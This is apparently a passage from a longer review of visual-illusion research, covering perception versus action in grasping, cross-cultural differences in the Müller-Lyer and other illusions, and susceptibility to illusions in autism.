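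### The two-streams hypothesis

Signals leave the first visual area of the cortex along two routes. The ventral stream runs along the side of the brain to the temporal lobe, and the dorsal stream runs over the top to the parietal lobe. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed in the early 1990s that the ventral stream supports recognition and conscious seeing, while the dorsal stream guides movements as they happen. In an example from Henke (2024), *Reexamining the Psychophysical Evidence for the Two Visual Streams*, the ventral stream lets someone notice a mug and decide to drink, and the dorsal stream sets their joint angles and the opening of their hand as they reach for it.

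The hypothesis gives a reason to expect size illusions not to fool the hand. Recognition has to work from any distance and angle, so comparing an object with its surroundings helps. To grasp an object, the hand has to close on its particular width, and the size of neighbouring objects is irrelevant.

Much of the early evidence came from one patient, known as D.F. Carbon monoxide poisoning had damaged her brain and left her unable to recognise shapes by sight, a condition called visual form agnosia. In 1991, Goodale, Milner and two colleagues reported that she could not say how wide a block was, or show its width with her finger and thumb. But when she reached to pick the block up, her fingers opened to suit its width before she touched it. Another patient, A.T., who had damage to the parietal lobes on both sides, perceived objects normally but grasped them badly.

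D.F.'s case is less clear than it first seemed. Thomas Schenk reported in 2012 that her advantage in grasping disappeared when she no longer felt an object at the end of each reach, which suggests that touch had been helping her. Goodale's group responded in 2014 with their own tests of tactile cues. Because one patient can't settle the matter, the debate moved to illusions in healthy people.

### The 1995 experiment

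Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale (1995), in *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand*, placed solid discs in two side-by-side Ebbinghaus rings, one of small circles and one of large circles. Fourteen people followed a rule such as "pick up the left disc if the two look the same size, and the right one if they look different", so their choice showed whether the two looked the same size to them. Sensors tracked the finger and thumb to measure the maximum grip aperture, which is the widest opening of the hand before it touches the disc. This opening is always wider than the object but normally grows with the object's size.

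People chose discs as the illusion would lead them to, but the true size of the disc largely determined their grip. The grip was still about 1.6 mm wider for discs among small circles than for discs among large ones, though many later writers leave this out. Henke, for example, says that the grip did not differ significantly with the illusion. According to *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* (2022), the difference in grip was about 65% of the effect on judgement, which puts the effect on judgement at roughly 2.5 mm.

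Volker Franz and colleagues argued that even this gap arose because the two tasks were not matched. People judged the discs by comparing them with each other, so both rings affected the answer, but they grasped only one disc at a time. In *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016) report that direct comparison gives an illusion about 50% larger than the sum of the illusions measured for each disc separately. Dividing the 2.5 mm effect on judgments by 1.5 gives about 1.7 mm, almost exactly the effect on grip.

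The effect on grip was also fairly stable across laboratories, ranging from 0.95 mm to 1.6 mm in six studies between 1995 and 2003 with 146 people in all. Some of them were too small for an effect of about a millimetre to be statistically significant, and their authors could report that the hand resisted the illusion. The measured effects on judgement varied much more.

### Correcting for slope

Part of that variation comes from manual estimation, a popular measure in which people show how large a disc looks by holding finger and thumb apart. It seems comparable to grasping because it uses the same fingers and sensors. Haffenden and Goodale (1998), in *The Effect of Pictorial Illusion on Prehension and Perception*, found that 17 people's estimates followed the illusion while their grip followed the true size.

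The trouble is that people exaggerate with their fingers. In that experiment, a disc that was really 1 mm larger raised the estimate by about 1.6 mm. An illusory millimetre should then also raise it by about 1.6 mm. Grasping goes the other way, and a real extra millimetre widens the grip by only about 0.8 mm. The amount by which a response changes for each real millimetre is its slope, and dividing the raw effect by the slope puts both tasks on the same scale. Kopiske and colleagues also express the result as a percentage of the target's size:

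$$i_{\text{corr}} = \frac{i_{\text{raw}}}{s} \cdot \frac{100}{t},$$

where $i_{\text{raw}}$ is the measured effect in millimetres, $s$ the slope and $t$ the size of the target. With invented numbers and a 30 mm disc:

| Task | Raw effect | Slope | Corrected effect | Share of the disc's size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual estimation | 2.4 mm | 1.6 | 1.5 mm | 5% |
| Grasping | 1.2 mm | 0.8 | 1.5 mm | 5% |

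Without the correction, the illusion seems to affect the estimate twice as much as the grip, which looks like good evidence for two visual streams, but the corrected effects are identical. The dispute therefore depends on whether the correction is justified. Goodale and others were sceptical of it for years. It assumes that a response changes as much for an illusory millimetre as for a real one, which seems reasonable for a measure that is supposed to reveal perceived size. It also can't create an effect on grip where there is none, since zero divided by 0.8 is zero.

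### Fingers and obstacles

Goodale's side had another explanation for the effect on grip, which was about one millimetre. In the usual figure, the large circles lie about a finger's width from the disc and the small ones lie closer. If the motor system treats the printed circles as obstacles, the fingers will aim for the gap inside the large ring, which narrows the grip, and open around the whole small ring, which widens it. This would look like an effect of the illusion even if the motor system judged the disc's size correctly. Goodale's laboratory reported that the effect on grip vanished when the gaps were equal. Franz and colleagues repeated the experiment with an extra condition and found that the effect remained.

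Kopiske and colleagues set out to resolve this contradiction in four laboratories, in Parma, Aberdeen, Hamburg and Erlangen. Franz and Schenk were both on the team, but the journal's reviewers, at least one of them a strong advocate of the two-streams hypothesis, approved the plan before anyone collected data. The experiment had 144 participants, 36 in each laboratory. They saw one ring at a time, with a disc of 28, 30 or 32 mm in the middle, and wore glasses that went opaque once the hand had moved 20 mm. The researchers varied the size of the circles and the gap separately. These were the average grips:

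| Circles | Gap to the disc | Maximum grip aperture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 3–5 mm | 69.1 mm |
| Small | 11–13 mm | 68.5 mm |
| Large | 3–5 mm | 68.0 mm |
| Large | 11–13 mm | 68.0 mm |

The second and third rows best test whether the grip follows perceived size or the fingers are avoiding obstacles. The grip should be wider for the large circles with the narrow gap if fingers avoid obstacles, but wider for the small circles with the wide gap if it follows perceived size. It was wider for the small circles (p = 0.008). The traditional comparison, between the first and last rows, gives an effect of 1.15 mm. Dividing by the grasping slope of 0.92 gives a corrected effect of about 1.25 mm, or 4% of a 30 mm disc.

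People also judged the discs by matching them to printed circles and by manual estimation, with and without sight of their hand. The slopes were 1.19, 1.41 and 1.60. After correction, eight of nine comparisons showed no significant difference between grasping and a perceptual task, and the ninth was not significant after adjustment for the number of tests. Before correction, manual estimation differed from grasping in every comparison and from matching in nearly all of them. The difference from matching is a good argument for the correction, because both tasks are supposed to measure perception.

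A further test needs almost no correction. For each person, the researchers chose two discs that looked about equal, one in a ring of large circles and one in a ring of small circles. The disc among large circles was 3.9% larger on average. If true size guided the grip, people should have opened their hands wider for that disc by nearly the same percentage, but the difference was only about 1%. The matching task also gave a difference of about 1%, so the discs had not looked perfectly equal, and the difference in grip matched the difference in how large they looked.

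The evidence from differences between individuals is weaker. If the same estimate of size guides both judgement and grip, people who show a strong illusion in judgement should also show a strong one in grip. Only five of nine correlations were reliably above zero, and the largest was 0.30. Weak correlations were to be expected because grip is a noisy measure, but they are not convincing evidence of a shared estimate.

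### The reply from Goodale's side

Robert Whitwell and Goodale published a commentary on the replication, and Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues answered it in *Do visual illusions affect grasping?* (2016). According to Kopiske and colleagues, Whitwell and Goodale accepted that a single Ebbinghaus ring affects grip about as much as judgement and that obstacles don't explain this, but argued that only a side-by-side pair of rings can test the hypothesis. Kopiske and colleagues objected that Goodale's group had itself used single rings in 2001 and called the result "compelling evidence". They also saw no reason why the dorsal stream should ignore the surroundings in a pair of rings but not in a single ring.

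Whitwell and Goodale also applied the slope correction to the 1998 data and still found a much larger effect on manual estimates than on grip. Kopiske and colleagues pointed out that the corrected estimates implied an illusion of 4.7 mm, while people in the same study who matched the discs directly showed an illusion of only 2.4 mm. These two perceptual measures differ by about a factor of two, so they are a poor standard for judging grip.

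Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2023), in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, then ran a new experiment with paired rings. They recruited 24 people, and most of their tests are based on 19. Each person said whether the discs looked the same or different, then either grasped one or showed its size with finger and thumb. The slopes were 0.84 for grasping and 1.15 for estimating, and after correction the estimates still followed the illusion while the grip did not. They also tracked people's eyes, because one explanation of this difference was that people look back and forth between the discs when they judge but stare at the target when they grasp. However, people looked back and forth least while preparing a manual estimate, the task in which the illusion was strong, so where people look doesn't explain the difference.

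This is the best evidence for Goodale's side on the Ebbinghaus figure, since it uses the correction his critics asked for. But the sample is small, and earlier studies found some effect on grip even with paired rings. People had also just said whether the discs looked the same, and someone who has said "different" may exaggerate the difference when showing size with their fingers. They said the same thing before grasping, though, so this could explain the result only if what people say influences their grip less, which is close to what Goodale claims.

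The Ponzo figure seems to offer a cleaner test. Ganel and Goodale (2024), in *Revisiting the effect of visual illusions on grasping*, describe a display in which the smaller of two objects looks larger, yet people open their hands wider for the larger one. A slope correction can't reverse the direction of an effect, but a mismatch between the tasks can. Suppose the real difference is 2 mm, and the illusion is 1.6 mm when people deal with each object separately, as they do when grasping, but 2.4 mm when they compare the two directly. The smaller object will then look 0.4 mm larger when compared directly, while the grip will be wider for the larger object, and both responses could come from the same visual system.

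### Positions instead of size

Jeroen Smeets and Eli Brenner reject the other researchers' assumption that the hand needs an estimate of size. On their account, grasping means moving the thumb to one place on the object and the finger to another, and the opening of the hand is a by-product of these two movements. In *10 Years of Illusions* (2006), they identified four steps between the 1995 result and the claim that action is immune to illusions, and called three of them doubtful.

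Suppose that a bar's ends lie 200 mm and 260 mm from the edge of a table, and an illusion makes the bar look 10% too long, or 66 mm. If the viewer still sees each end in the right place, the finger and thumb go to those places and the grip fits the bar's true length of 60 mm. A bar can't be 66 mm long with its ends 60 mm apart, but the visual system may estimate length and position separately, without making them consistent.

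Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020), in *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*, found that a version of the diagonal illusion changed judgements by about 10% but left grasping unaffected. They had expected people to guide their grasp by size for small objects and by positions for large ones, but object size made no difference. They concluded that the Ebbinghaus figure is unusual because it changes perceived positions as well as size. This would explain why it affects grip when most size illusions don't. But without an independent measure of perceived position for each illusion, the account could explain any result after the fact.

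### Recent work

Researchers have not reached agreement since the replication. Chen, Zhang and Saunders (2021) varied the size, distance and density of the circles. Their title, *Dual Processes Underlie the Effect of the Ebbinghaüs Illusion*, indicates that they think more than the size illusion affects grip. In a master's thesis at York University in Canada, Tassone (2025) treats the split between perception and action as well established in young adults and uses a Ponzo board to test whether it persists in people aged 60 to 95.

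Göhringer, Löhr-Limpens and colleagues (2026), in *Correction*, fixed some mislabelled data in a 2019 paper whose title states that grasping distinguishes sizes less accurately than perception does. The correction did not change the paper's conclusion. In one corrected analysis, people opened their hands to an average of 70.1 mm for the smaller object and 70.9 mm for the larger, whether or not they had judged the size correctly. This does not necessarily show that the hand had information the person lacked, because averaging over many trials can reveal a difference that is only faint in each grip.

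### Which output the illusion changes

Henke distinguishes two claims that the debate often conflates: that perception and action use different representations of the same object, and that separate systems produce them. Separate systems, as Goodale and Milner describe them, imply separate representations, but a single system could also produce two. Henke thinks the illusion experiments support the first claim strongly and the second only moderately. The Ebbinghaus evidence is too contested to justify that much confidence, but he also relies on other illusions. In a 2006 experiment with the hollow-face illusion, people judged a small magnet on the mask to be about where it would be on a normal, protruding face. When they tried to flick it off, their hands went to its real distance, even though goggles blocked their view as the movement began.

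If the replication is right about the Ebbinghaus figure, a single distorted estimate probably guides both the spoken answer and the grip. If Goodale is right, the figure distorts the ventral stream's estimate, but the hand uses a different one. On Smeets and Brenner's account, an illusion can distort an object's perceived length without distorting the perceived positions of its ends. Saying that the figure deceived "the visual system" would be accurate only on the first account, and only for this figure.

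The formal definition of an adversarial example is ambiguous when researchers apply it to people, because a person can respond by speaking, choosing or moving. One picture could therefore count as adversarial for speech but not for grip. A picture's effect can also differ from one movement to another. *Deceptive illusory cues can influence orthogonally directed manual length estimations* (2025) cites studies in which visual illusions led people to lift their toes higher when climbing stairs, which makes them less likely to trip.

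## Differences between cultures and individuals

An illusion's strength also depends on the viewer. Researchers in the 1960s reported that some groups of people hardly see the Müller-Lyer illusion, and psychologists still disagree about whether this is true and what it would imply.

### The 1960s survey

The cross-cultural comparisons began with the British anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers. Amir and Firestone recount that he took a sliding version of the Müller-Lyer figure to the Torres Strait, north of Australia, and published the results in 1901. Murray Islanders saw a weaker illusion than English adults did. Rivers suspected that this was because the islanders focused on the figure differently, rather than because their surroundings had changed how they saw.

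*The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception* (Segall, Campbell and Herskovits, 1968) summarises a six-year project in which fieldworkers collected answers from 1,878 people in 14 non-European locations and the United States. McCauley and Henrich list 17 groups, counting later additions. Eleven of these were African farming peoples. The others included San foragers from the Kalahari, Aboriginal foragers in Australia, the Hanunóo of the Philippines, gold miners near Johannesburg, white South Africans and Americans.

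The Müller-Lyer test had 12 drawings, which varied in the actual difference in length between two red lines. People said which line was longer, and their score was the number of answers that agreed with the illusion. To avoid misunderstandings, the fieldworkers first gave a short comprehension test, and the drawings left a gap between the red lines and the fins.

Popular Science's *Are These Lines The Same Height?* reports that the Müller-Lyer illusion was about 20% for adults in Evanston, Illinois, and 13% to 15% for white South Africans and for students at Northwestern University. The San saw the lines as almost identical, and the Suku and Bété, two of the African farming groups, saw at most a very slight difference. Northwestern is in Evanston, so two samples from the same town differed by at least five points. A gap of that size between two societies is therefore weak evidence of a cultural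 difference, but a gap of 20 points is much stronger evidence.

Segall and colleagues explained the pattern with the carpentered-world hypothesis, the idea that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to see the fins as corners, as in Gregory's theory. Experience with pictures might teach the same habit.

They made a different prediction for the horizontal-vertical illusion, in which an upright line looks longer than an equal flat one. On an open plain, a long stretch of ground running away from the viewer makes only a short vertical image, so people who live there should learn to see short vertical extents as long. The researchers expected the illusion to be strongest for plains dwellers, moderate for city dwellers and weakest for forest dwellers. The results fitted this prediction, with a few exceptions. Western samples scored higher than the others on the Müller-Lyer figure,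 but many non-Western samples scored higher than Western ones on the horizontal-vertical figure.

Segall and colleagues put most weight on the finding that a group could score lower than others on one illusion and higher on another, and it is their best evidence. If people had misunderstood the questions, their answers should have become noisier on every figure. Confusion does not as easily explain why the difference between groups reversed from one illusion to another.

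If people learn the Müller-Lyer illusion from buildings, it should grow stronger during childhood, but children usually saw a stronger illusion than adults did. Segall and colleagues replied that a real test would need younger children than anyone had yet studied.

### Why the survey became famous

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, argued that psychologists had drawn conclusions about all of humanity from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The Müller-Lyer survey was their leading example. If people differ even in how long a line looks, researchers can't assume that anything else in the mind is universal. Henrich and colleagues called the illusion "a kind of culturally evolved by-product". McCauley and Henrich had already suggested that most people in history probably did not see it, since they grew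 up in surroundings more like the San's than Evanston's.

This claim has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, surroundings create the illusion, so people without the right experience don't see it. In the weak version, everyone has some tendency to see it, and experience makes it larger or smaller. Amir and Firestone mainly argue against the strong version, though they think many of their arguments also count against the weak one.

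### The arguments against a cultural origin

Amir and Firestone's first argument is that animals also see the illusion. Besides guppies, they cite pigeons, parakeets, capuchin monkeys, horses and bearded dragons. Studies that reported results for each animal found the illusion in every parakeet, pigeon and capuchin. The horses could have learned from the corners of their barn, but the guppies had seen almost nothing built by people. Animals may see the illusion for a different reason than people do, so although this argument shows that culture is unnecessary in general, culture could still play a part in humans.

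The second argument uses the laser scans of landscapes mentioned earlier, which show that the world itself is biased in the direction of the illusion. The bias was no stronger when Howe and Purves, who made the scans, added scenes containing buildings. This also counts against the weak version, because carpentry would add nothing to what people already learn from grass and trees. Henrich and his co-authors had argued in 2022 that the scans support their side, since they show minds adjusting to the patterns around them. Amir and Firestone answer that this adjustment could have happened during evolution. In any case, the groups who supposedly don't see the illusion also live among hills and grassland.

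Their third argument is that the illusion doesn't need corners. Besides versions made of semicircles and dots, they show one made of faces in profile, which turn towards or away from each other. People in every society turn this way, so a defender of the cultural account would have to explain why this version is different or predict that people in some societies won't see the illusion in it.

Fourth, the illusion occurs in touch. Two studies included people blind from birth, who felt the illusion at least as strongly as sighted people did. Nobody has proposed how seeing buildings could affect them.

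### Children who had just gained sight

The fifth argument comes from *Immediate susceptibility to visual illusions after sight onset* (Gandhi, Kalia and colleagues, 2015). They tested nine children in India, aged 8 to 16, who had been born with dense cataracts (clouded lenses that block vision) in both eyes. Surgeons replaced the lens in one eye, and the child wore a patch over it for 48 hours. Soon after the patch came off, each child looked at several versions of the Müller-Lyer figure and said which line was longer. All nine chose the line with outward fins every time. They also saw the Ponzo illusion.

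Henrich and his co-authors objected in 2022 that the sample was tiny, that the measure was crude and that nobody knew how much the children had seen earlier in life. On the first point, Amir and Firestone note that nine guessing children would all pick the predicted line with a probability of only

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^9 = \tfrac{1}{512}.$$

Even that overstates the chance, since each child answered more than once. Parents had noticed the children's blindness within months of birth, and eye examinations were consistent with their accounts. Some children may have been able to tell light from dark or see a hand waving close to the eye, but that is far less vision than the carpentered-world hypothesis requires.

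The objection about the measure is stronger, because choosing the longer line doesn't show how large the illusion is. The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that visual experience creates the illusion, but it doesn't establish how much experience changes its size.

Gregory had reported the opposite result for a man who was blind from infancy and gained sight at about fifty. The man was largely unaffected by the illusions, and Gregory said this case gave him the idea for his theory. A group tested under controlled conditions deserves more weight than one patient, but the two results conflict.

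### Problems in the original data

Amir and Firestone also consulted the fieldworkers' descriptions of each place. Only the San and the Zulu lived mainly in round or curved dwellings. The table compares the surroundings of six groups with how strongly each group experienced the illusion.

| Group | Surroundings | Müller-Lyer illusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San | Curved windbreaks, no rectangular tools | Among the three weakest |
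| Bété | Rectangular houses, doors and windows | Among the three weakest |
| Johannesburg miners | A mine, with much of European origin | Among the three weakest |
| Ijaw | Nearly perfectly rectangular houses | Below average |
| Zulu | Mostly round huts | Slightly above average |
| Evanston adults | Highly carpentered | About 20% |

The San and Evanston fit the carpentered-world hypothesis, but the four groups between them don't. The survey had no numerical measure of carpentry, only a questionnaire filled in by one person at each site, so the sites are hard to rank. Gregory had cited the Zulu as people who don't experience such illusions, although they scored above most of the other groups.

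Results from other surveys vary. In 1905, Rivers reported that the Urali and Sholaga, forest peoples in India, saw a stronger illusion than the English. In a 1970 study, rural Xhosa people in South Africa saw a stronger illusion than urban Xhosa people, but did not differ from white students.

Segall and colleagues' methods raise further doubts. Fieldworkers relied on interpreters and couldn't always be sure what participants had been told. One said that after testing 10 or 20 people he felt an impulse to correct anyone who gave an unexpected answer. Acting on that impulse would have made a group's answers more alike, but not necessarily closer to the hypothesis, because his expectations came from the people he had already tested. Amir and Firestone nevertheless treat it as bias towards the hypothesis.

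The most serious criticism of Segall and colleagues is that they dropped participants whose answers looked careless, in some samples more than half. One reason for exclusion was choosing the line with outward fins every time. Anyone whose illusion was larger than the biggest real difference in length in the set would do that, so the rule removed some of the people who saw the illusion most strongly. With everyone included, the Zulu came closer to the Western samples. However, Segall and colleagues also analysed all 1,878 sets of answers and reported substantially identical results. Both can be true if the exclusions changed the results of individual groups but not the overall contrast between Western and non-Western samples.

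The evidence makes the strong version very unlikely. The weak version has better support, some of it from work that didn't rely on interpreters' forced-choice questions. In *Visual attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures*, children adjusted one part of a Müller-Lyer figure, a Sander parallelogram (in which two equal diagonals look different) and two Ebbinghaus figures. The average illusion was 20.1% in urban Germany, 17.7% in urban Japan and 13.9% in rural Cameroon. This gap did not differ reliably from one figure to another. Exposure to carpentered buildings should matter more for a figure made of angles than for a ring of circles, so a general habit of paying attention to what surrounds an object would explain these results better.

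Groups also differ in schooling. PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* describes a study that compared people with similar social and economic backgrounds but different levels of literacy. Literacy made no detectable difference to 16 illusions of shape and 6 of colour. However, the participants answered yes-or-no questions, which would miss modest differences in the strength of the illusions.

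### The Himba and the Coffer illusion

Earlier researchers had found that the Himba, a semi-nomadic people in Namibia, see a weaker Ebbinghaus illusion than English people do, and that the illusion was stronger in villagers who had visited a town even once. Amir and Firestone point out that people choose when to go to town, sometimes for reasons such as health, so the visits may not have caused the difference. The number of visits also had no effect on the illusion's strength, although it should have if exposure to the town were changing people's vision.

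A newer and more striking result comes from the Coffer illusion, a drawing made of straight lines that can be seen as rows of rectangular panels or as circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba from traditional villages saw only circles or saw them first. According to blue News (2025), 81% of the Western group saw only rectangles and none saw only circles, while 48% of the villagers saw only circles and fewer than 2% saw only rectangles. About half of the villagers therefore seem to have seen both shapes, compared with about a fifth of the Western group.

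The researchers suggest that people who live among rectangular buildings recognise rectangles more easily, and traditional Himba huts are round. But villages in Namibia also differ from Britain and America in schooling, exposure to pictures and screens, and experience of being tested, and this kind of comparison can't separate those causes. When Scientific American reported on the work in 2025, it advised caution because the work had not yet been peer reviewed. Amir and Firestone had earlier suggested that cultural effects on images with two interpretations may come from what people attend to, not from how vision processes the picture.

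The Coffer result also provides little evidence about errors. The drawing contains both shapes, so it is a multistable figure like the duck-rabbit, and neither group is wrong. The study tested which of two correct answers comes first, whereas the Müller-Lyer survey was about whether culture can remove a mistake.

The preprint *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* extends the comparison to figures that, unlike the Coffer drawing, involve mistakes, such as the café wall. Gregory attributes the café wall illusion to nerve signals, not knowledge, so on his account it would be surprising if rural Himba people saw its rows differently. The café wall would also be a better test than the Coffer drawing of whether culture changes illusions.

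### Is susceptibility a single trait?

People within one society also differ in how strongly they see illusions, and there are reasons to expect someone who sees one illusion strongly to see others strongly. In the Bayesian models described earlier, people with noisier senses should rely more on their priors in every task. People who habitually take in a whole scene should also be more affected by any inducer.

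Mundy (2014), in *Testing day*, showed that this second factor matters. He randomly assigned 306 people to groups. For five minutes, one group reported the large shapes in Navon figures, which are large shapes made up of small ones, and another group reported the small shapes. Everyone then adjusted a line to match a Müller-Lyer figure. The illusion was stronger than in a control group for people who had attended to the large shapes, and weaker for those who had attended to the small ones. Part of what looks like a fixed difference between people or cultures may therefore be a habit of attention that a few minutes of practice can shift. Rivers had suggested something similar about the Murray Islanders.

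There is weaker evidence that a single trait underlies susceptibility to different illusions. *A cross-cultural study of susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo illusions* reports no association between susceptibility to the two illusions within groups. Asking people to think of the Ponzo figure in perspective strengthened the illusion only for those familiar with Western culture and used to reading depth in pictures. Tilting observers also strengthened the Ponzo illusion but not the Müller-Lyer. By contrast, Amir and Firestone cite work in which people who saw a strong Müller-Lyer illusion also felt a strong one by touch. A person's susceptibility seems to be more consistent between sight and touch than between different figures.

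Grzeczkowski, Cretenoud and their colleagues have likewise found mostly weak correlations between illusions, while Makowski and colleagues claim that a general factor underlies them. The two findings are less contradictory than they sound. Noisy measurement hides real correlations. If the true correlation between two illusions is 0.5 and only 60% of the variation in each set of scores is reliable, the expected correlation is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Even a genuinely weak correlation can produce a general factor if it appears everywhere. Suppose that every pair among $n$ illusions has a correlation of $r$ because of one shared cause. The correlation between a person's average score and that cause is

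$$\sqrt{\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}}.$$

With ten illusions and $r = 0.1$, this is about 0.73, although the shared cause explains only 10% of the variation in any single illusion. Someone could then predict a person's average susceptibility quite well but hardly predict how strongly that person will see the next illusion.

A general factor could also come from habits that aren't visual, such as answering hastily or distrusting trick pictures, which people would bring to every figure. Researchers can reduce this problem by including control images that contain no illusion, where these habits should still show up.

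Age differences are among the better established. Recent work cited by Amir and Firestone confirms that children see a stronger Müller-Lyer illusion than adults. This fits poorly with the carpentered-world hypothesis but well with Dewar's idea that people gradually learn to attend to the shaft and ignore the fins.

### Do illusions transfer between people?

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, and researchers usually suspect this is because networks trained on similar data learn similar weaknesses. The direction of the Müller-Lyer illusion transfers at least as well between groups of people. The groups least affected by the illusion saw little or no difference between the lines, rather than a reversed illusion.

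The strength of an illusion transfers less well. Suppose a line looks 20.1% too long to the average German child and 13.9% too long to the average Cameroonian child, the figures from the study of five-year-olds. If a designer makes the line 15% shorter than its neighbour, the German child still sees it as longer, but the Cameroonian child correctly sees it as shorter. A stronger inducer would fool both, much as a larger change to a photograph usually fools more networks.

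How widely people share an illusion does not reliably show whether it is innate or learned. A universal illusion could be learned, because natural images have similar statistics everywhere, which is why networks like MotionNet acquire the same error as people. An illusion that varies between people could reflect genes, as the twin study of the dress suggested for part of the disagreement over its colors, or habits of attention that leave the rest of vision unchanged.

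The children Gandhi and colleagues tested offer a better way to isolate the effect of visual experience, because researchers know roughly when that experience began. Researchers could measure the size of the illusion in such children by adjustment on their first day of sight and again over the following years. Any change would show what experience adds to an illusion that was already there.

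## Illusions in autism and schizophrenia

Researchers have proposed that autistic people's vision may make less use of past experience than other people's, however much experience they have had. Autism affects social communication and often brings unusual reactions to light, sound or touch. Researchers have made similar proposals about schizophrenia, a severe disorder that affects about 1% of people and can cause delusions and hallucinations. If either group relies less on expectations from experience, it should be less susceptible to illusions that those expectations cause.

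### Two reasons to be less fooled

Elizabeth Pellicano and David Burr proposed in 2012 that autistic people have weaker priors. In the speed model from earlier, a weaker prior is a broader bell curve, which pulls the estimate less far from the sensory measurement. Jon Brock proposed instead that the prior is normal but the sensory measurement is more precise.

The two accounts can predict exactly the same illusion. Suppose that real speeds have a spread of 10 around zero, and that an observer's estimate is $k$ times the measurement. The average squared error is then

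$$(1-k)^2 \cdot 10^2 + k^2 \sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sensory noise. The first term is the cost of pulling every estimate towards zero, and the second is the noise that remains. The table compares five invented observers, with $k$ worked out from the prior that each one uses.

| Observer | Spread of the prior | Noise | Underestimate of speed | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
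| Well-matched prior | 10 | 5 | 20% | 20 |
| Weaker prior | 20 | 5 | 6% | 22.5 |
| No prior | None | 5 | 0% | 25 |
| Sharper senses | 10 | 2.5 | 6% | 5.9 |
| Overly strong prior | 5 | 5 | 50% | 31.3 |

The observer without a prior never shows the illusion but does 25% worse on this measure in ordinary conditions. Dropping the prior raises the error by only 4% when the noise is 2, but doubles it when the noise is 10. A person with weak priors might therefore do almost as well as anyone else in good light but much worse in fog.

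The weaker prior and the sharper senses both reduce the underestimate to 6%, but the weaker prior makes vision slightly worse overall, while the sharper senses make it much better. An experimenter can tell them apart by also measuring the smallest difference a person can detect. In this model, a prior shrinks the differences between estimates and the noise in them by the same factor, so weakening the prior leaves this threshold unchanged, while sharper senses would lower it.

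These predictions apply only to illusions that priors cause. Manning and colleagues note that the Kanizsa triangle is easy to explain with priors, while the Ebbinghaus illusion may come from early visual processing that doesn't involve them. Weak central coherence, an older theory that autistic people process details more independently of their surroundings, does predict a weaker Ebbinghaus illusion in autism.

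### Conflicting results in autism

Manning and colleagues describe the first test of illusions in autism, which Francesca Happé ran in 1996. She showed six illusions on cards to 25 autistic people aged 8 to 16 and asked simple questions, such as whether two circles were the same size. The autistic group fell for fewer illusions than 21 typically developing children of the same mental age and 21 children with learning difficulties. The exception was the Müller-Lyer figure, which most of the autistic group also fell for.

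Other researchers had mixed success in repeating this result. One team gave the same task to 17 autistic children aged 4 to 9 and found no difference from other children. Another gave a similar task to 15 autistic adults and found them less susceptible. When Danielle Ropar and Peter Mitchell had 23 autistic children and teenagers adjust the figures, the Ponzo and Ebbinghaus illusions were as strong as in the comparison groups, the horizontal-vertical illusion was weaker, and the Müller-Lyer illusion was stronger.

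Manning and colleagues suspected that some of these differences arose from how people answered. A child who isn't sure what they see can use a rule instead, such as "the one with big circles around it is smaller". Many children in the study said they knew the illusions from science books and television.

Their main task made such rules useless. For example, a reference disc in a ring of small circles stayed at the top of the screen, and the child chose which of two discs below was closer to the reference in size. Both of these discs were in rings of large circles, so a rule about rings couldn't help the child choose. One was 5% larger or smaller than the reference, and the other was 1% to 16% larger than the first.

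The illusion averaged 43% in 29 autistic children and 56% in 33 typically developing children, and the Müller-Lyer illusion averaged 74% and 84%. Neither difference was significant, and children within each group varied widely. The percentages are large because each adds the effects of both kinds of inducer and then doubles the total.

Manning and colleagues also used two older methods. In one, they asked whether the parts of a figure were the same size, as Happé had, and the groups did not differ significantly. They excluded 16 children from the Ebbinghaus test and 25 from the Müller-Lyer test for saying, in control trials, that two identical plain circles or lines were different. Mistakes like these come from misunderstanding or guessing, and an experiment without control trials would count them as illusions.

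With the method of adjustment, the Müller-Lyer illusion was stronger in the autistic children (51% against 40%, p = 0.015). But the autistic children also set a line without fins about 2.4% too long, while the other children were nearly accurate. Manning and colleagues think the difference probably comes from how the children decided that two lines matched. That is plausible, but different combinations of children did the three tasks, so differences between the methods may partly reflect differences between the children. All the children in Manning's study had an IQ above 70, whereas verbal IQ in Happé's autistic group ranged from 40 to 92.

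*Intact Susceptibility to Visual Illusions in Autistic Individuals* (2025) tested 41 autistic and 40 non-autistic people, mostly young adults, with 144 forced choices per illusion. The third figure tests whether a rectangle's height changes how wide it looks.

| Figure | Illusion, autistic | Illusion, non-autistic | Smallest detectable difference, autistic | Smallest detectable difference, non-autistic |
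| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ponzo | 39.4% | 35.6% | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| Ebbinghaus | 46.3% | 43.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| Height-width | 2.3% | 1.8% | 4.8% | 4.6% |

No difference between the groups was significant. The autistic group's illusions were slightly larger, whereas both Bayesian accounts predict smaller ones. Its thresholds were not reliably lower, so there was no sign of sharper senses.

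With only about 35 people per group after exclusions, each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. In Manning and colleagues' main task, the Ebbinghaus illusion was 0.27 standard deviations smaller in the autistic group, and in the 2025 study it was 0.24 larger. Combining the two results, weighted by precision, gives a more precise estimate of almost exactly zero difference, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.35 either way. This rough calculation rules out a large difference, but not a small one.

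### Testing a prior directly

Size illusions test the weak-prior hypothesis only indirectly, because researchers disagree about whether priors cause them. In *The light-from-above prior is intact in autistic children* (2017), Croydon, Karaminis and colleagues, including Pellicano and Burr, tested the light-from-above bias, which has a much clearer link to a prior.

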